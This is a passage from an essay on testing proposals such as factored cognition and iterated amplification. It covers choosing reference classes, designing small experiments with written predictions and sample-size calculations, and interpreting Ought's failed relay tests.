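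The choice of reference class can matter more than the picture. Suppose that 20% of the attempts in one class succeeded and 60% in another. A good picture with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 raises the first figure to 25% and the second to 67%. Wentworth and Wei Dai were in effect arguing about this choice when they disagreed over how much people can learn about HCH from human institutions.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same difficulty in construction. A broad class, such as all roads, provides plenty of data about projects that have little in common, while a narrow one may contain too few projects to support reliable conclusions. For fusion power plants, which nobody has built, they cite a suggestion to use other equally new and complex projects for comparison.

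For copies, it is probably best to use a different reference class for each step of the inference. Hospital handovers and programming relays are good guides to what notes leave out, but not to whether ten identical jurors would convict the wrong person. Repeated guesses by one person are a better guide to that. Teams of AI agents now come closest to the whole arrangement, but their results depend so much on the task that "a team of agents" is too broad a class to be much use. A narrower class, such as "a team of agents on tasks where a computer can check each piece", is better.

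The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns planners that adjusting for the special features of a project can bring back the optimism that the method was meant to remove, unless objective evidence supports the adjustment. A researcher who chooses companies as the class, for example, might double their success rate because copies don't compete for promotion. The Lego builders' results would be one source of objective evidence about copies, because the builders had little reason to compete within a team and still became less efficient as it grew.

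### Designing a small test

A researcher can get much stronger evidence by running a small version of the part of the proposal they are least sure of than by imagining it. Before starting, they should fix the settings that these arguments often leave open, such as how long each copy works and how much it can read. They should then write down a numerical prediction and the result that would change their mind. Otherwise almost any outcome can seem to fit what they imagined.

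In one of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, a model that had to keep thinking between experiments often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, without being prompted to. It used its computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently as before, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. The model also read more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions. The better reason to write predictions down is that memory is unreliable. After METR's trial, programmers still believed that AI had saved them time, although the measurements showed that it had slowed them down.

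Suppose the doubt concerns notes. Ought's relay couldn't separate how much relying on notes hurts performance from how much working with strangers does, but a test with three groups could. The researcher would choose programming puzzles that about 80% of volunteers can solve in an uninterrupted hour. One group would work for the full hour. Everyone else would work for half an hour, including the time spent writing a page of notes. A week later, a coin flip would decide whether each of them continues from their own notes or switches to a puzzle they haven't seen, with a stranger's notes. They would then have another half hour, including reading time.

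The coin flip comes after everyone has written their notes, so nobody can tailor them to a particular reader, and the notes should be about equally good in both groups. A copy would probably do worse than the people with their own notes, who remember some of the puzzle after a week, and better than the people with a stranger's notes, who think differently from the writer. The two groups should therefore give rough upper and lower limits on how well a copy would do. However, a stranger might sometimes do better than a copy by avoiding a mistake that the writer and the copy would both keep making.

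The number of attempts depends on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two solution rates and p is their average, each group needs about

n = (1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell a solution rate of 80% from one of 40%, n is about 23. Three groups would need 69 attempts of an hour each, which is not much more than the 48 hours that Ought's volunteers spent on their relay. Telling 80% from 60% would take about 82 attempts per group. The attempts should use many different puzzles and different people, because 23 attempts at one unusually hard puzzle would mostly measure that puzzle.

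Now suppose that an optimist has predicted that people with a stranger's notes will solve 70% of their puzzles, and a sceptic has predicted 40%. If they solve 16 out of 23, the likelihood ratio in the optimist's favour is

(0.7/0.4)¹⁶ × (0.3/0.6)⁷ ≈ 60.

Someone who had given the optimist's figure a 20% chance and the sceptic's 80% should now give the optimist's about 94%. If they solve only 13, the ratio is about 1.4, hardly more than the picture supplied, and the researcher needs more attempts. Even a ratio of 60 would be evidence about only a single handover on an hour-long puzzle, and a tree of copies might contain thousands of handovers on much harder problems.

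The researcher could run the same test with AI agents at much lower cost. An agent that starts with an empty context and a predecessor's notes is in exactly the copy's situation, which no human volunteer can be. A second model can play the stranger. The puzzles would have to be new, since a model may have seen the solutions to published ones during training. The results would apply to that model and not to Hugh, but developers would be deploying a model anyway.

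### What a failed test shows

A disappointing result is hard to interpret if the test was very difficult. Shah said Ought tended to choose experiments whose success would help to make a case for safety, and not ones whose failure would show that factored cognition couldn't work. For example, Ought talked about having people with limited time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read. Success would have been remarkable, but Shah didn't expect a small number of people to manage it without extra tricks, such as automating some of the splitting or reusing earlier answers, and he didn't think Ought expected it either.

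The table shows how much tests can differ. In each row, the researcher starts with 20% confidence that the proposal is sound. The pass rates are again invented.

| Test | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining copies | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| A very hard task | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |
| An easy task | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

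On these figures, failing the very hard task is almost no evidence against the proposal, because most sound proposals would fail it too. This is a fair defence of factored cognition against critics who point to Ought's relay, where volunteers solved four of 40 puzzles. When asked, Shah agreed that, on his view, iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate such a feat with people. But if supporters of a proposal run only tests that they expect it to fail, they can keep their confidence through any number of failures.

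Supporters therefore also need an easy test, and they should say beforehand that failing it would count heavily against the proposal. Christiano and colleagues suggest a good candidate, because their method needs a group of copies to do at least slightly better than one copy. Shah accepted that this must remain true as the group grows. A researcher could give one set of teams a single level of helpers and another set two levels, with the same time per worker and questions too large for one worker to read. Ought's film-review experiment may have been too small to settle this. If a much larger experiment also found no improvement, on tasks both sides had agreed were suitable, supporters would have to explain why a third or a tenth level should do any better.
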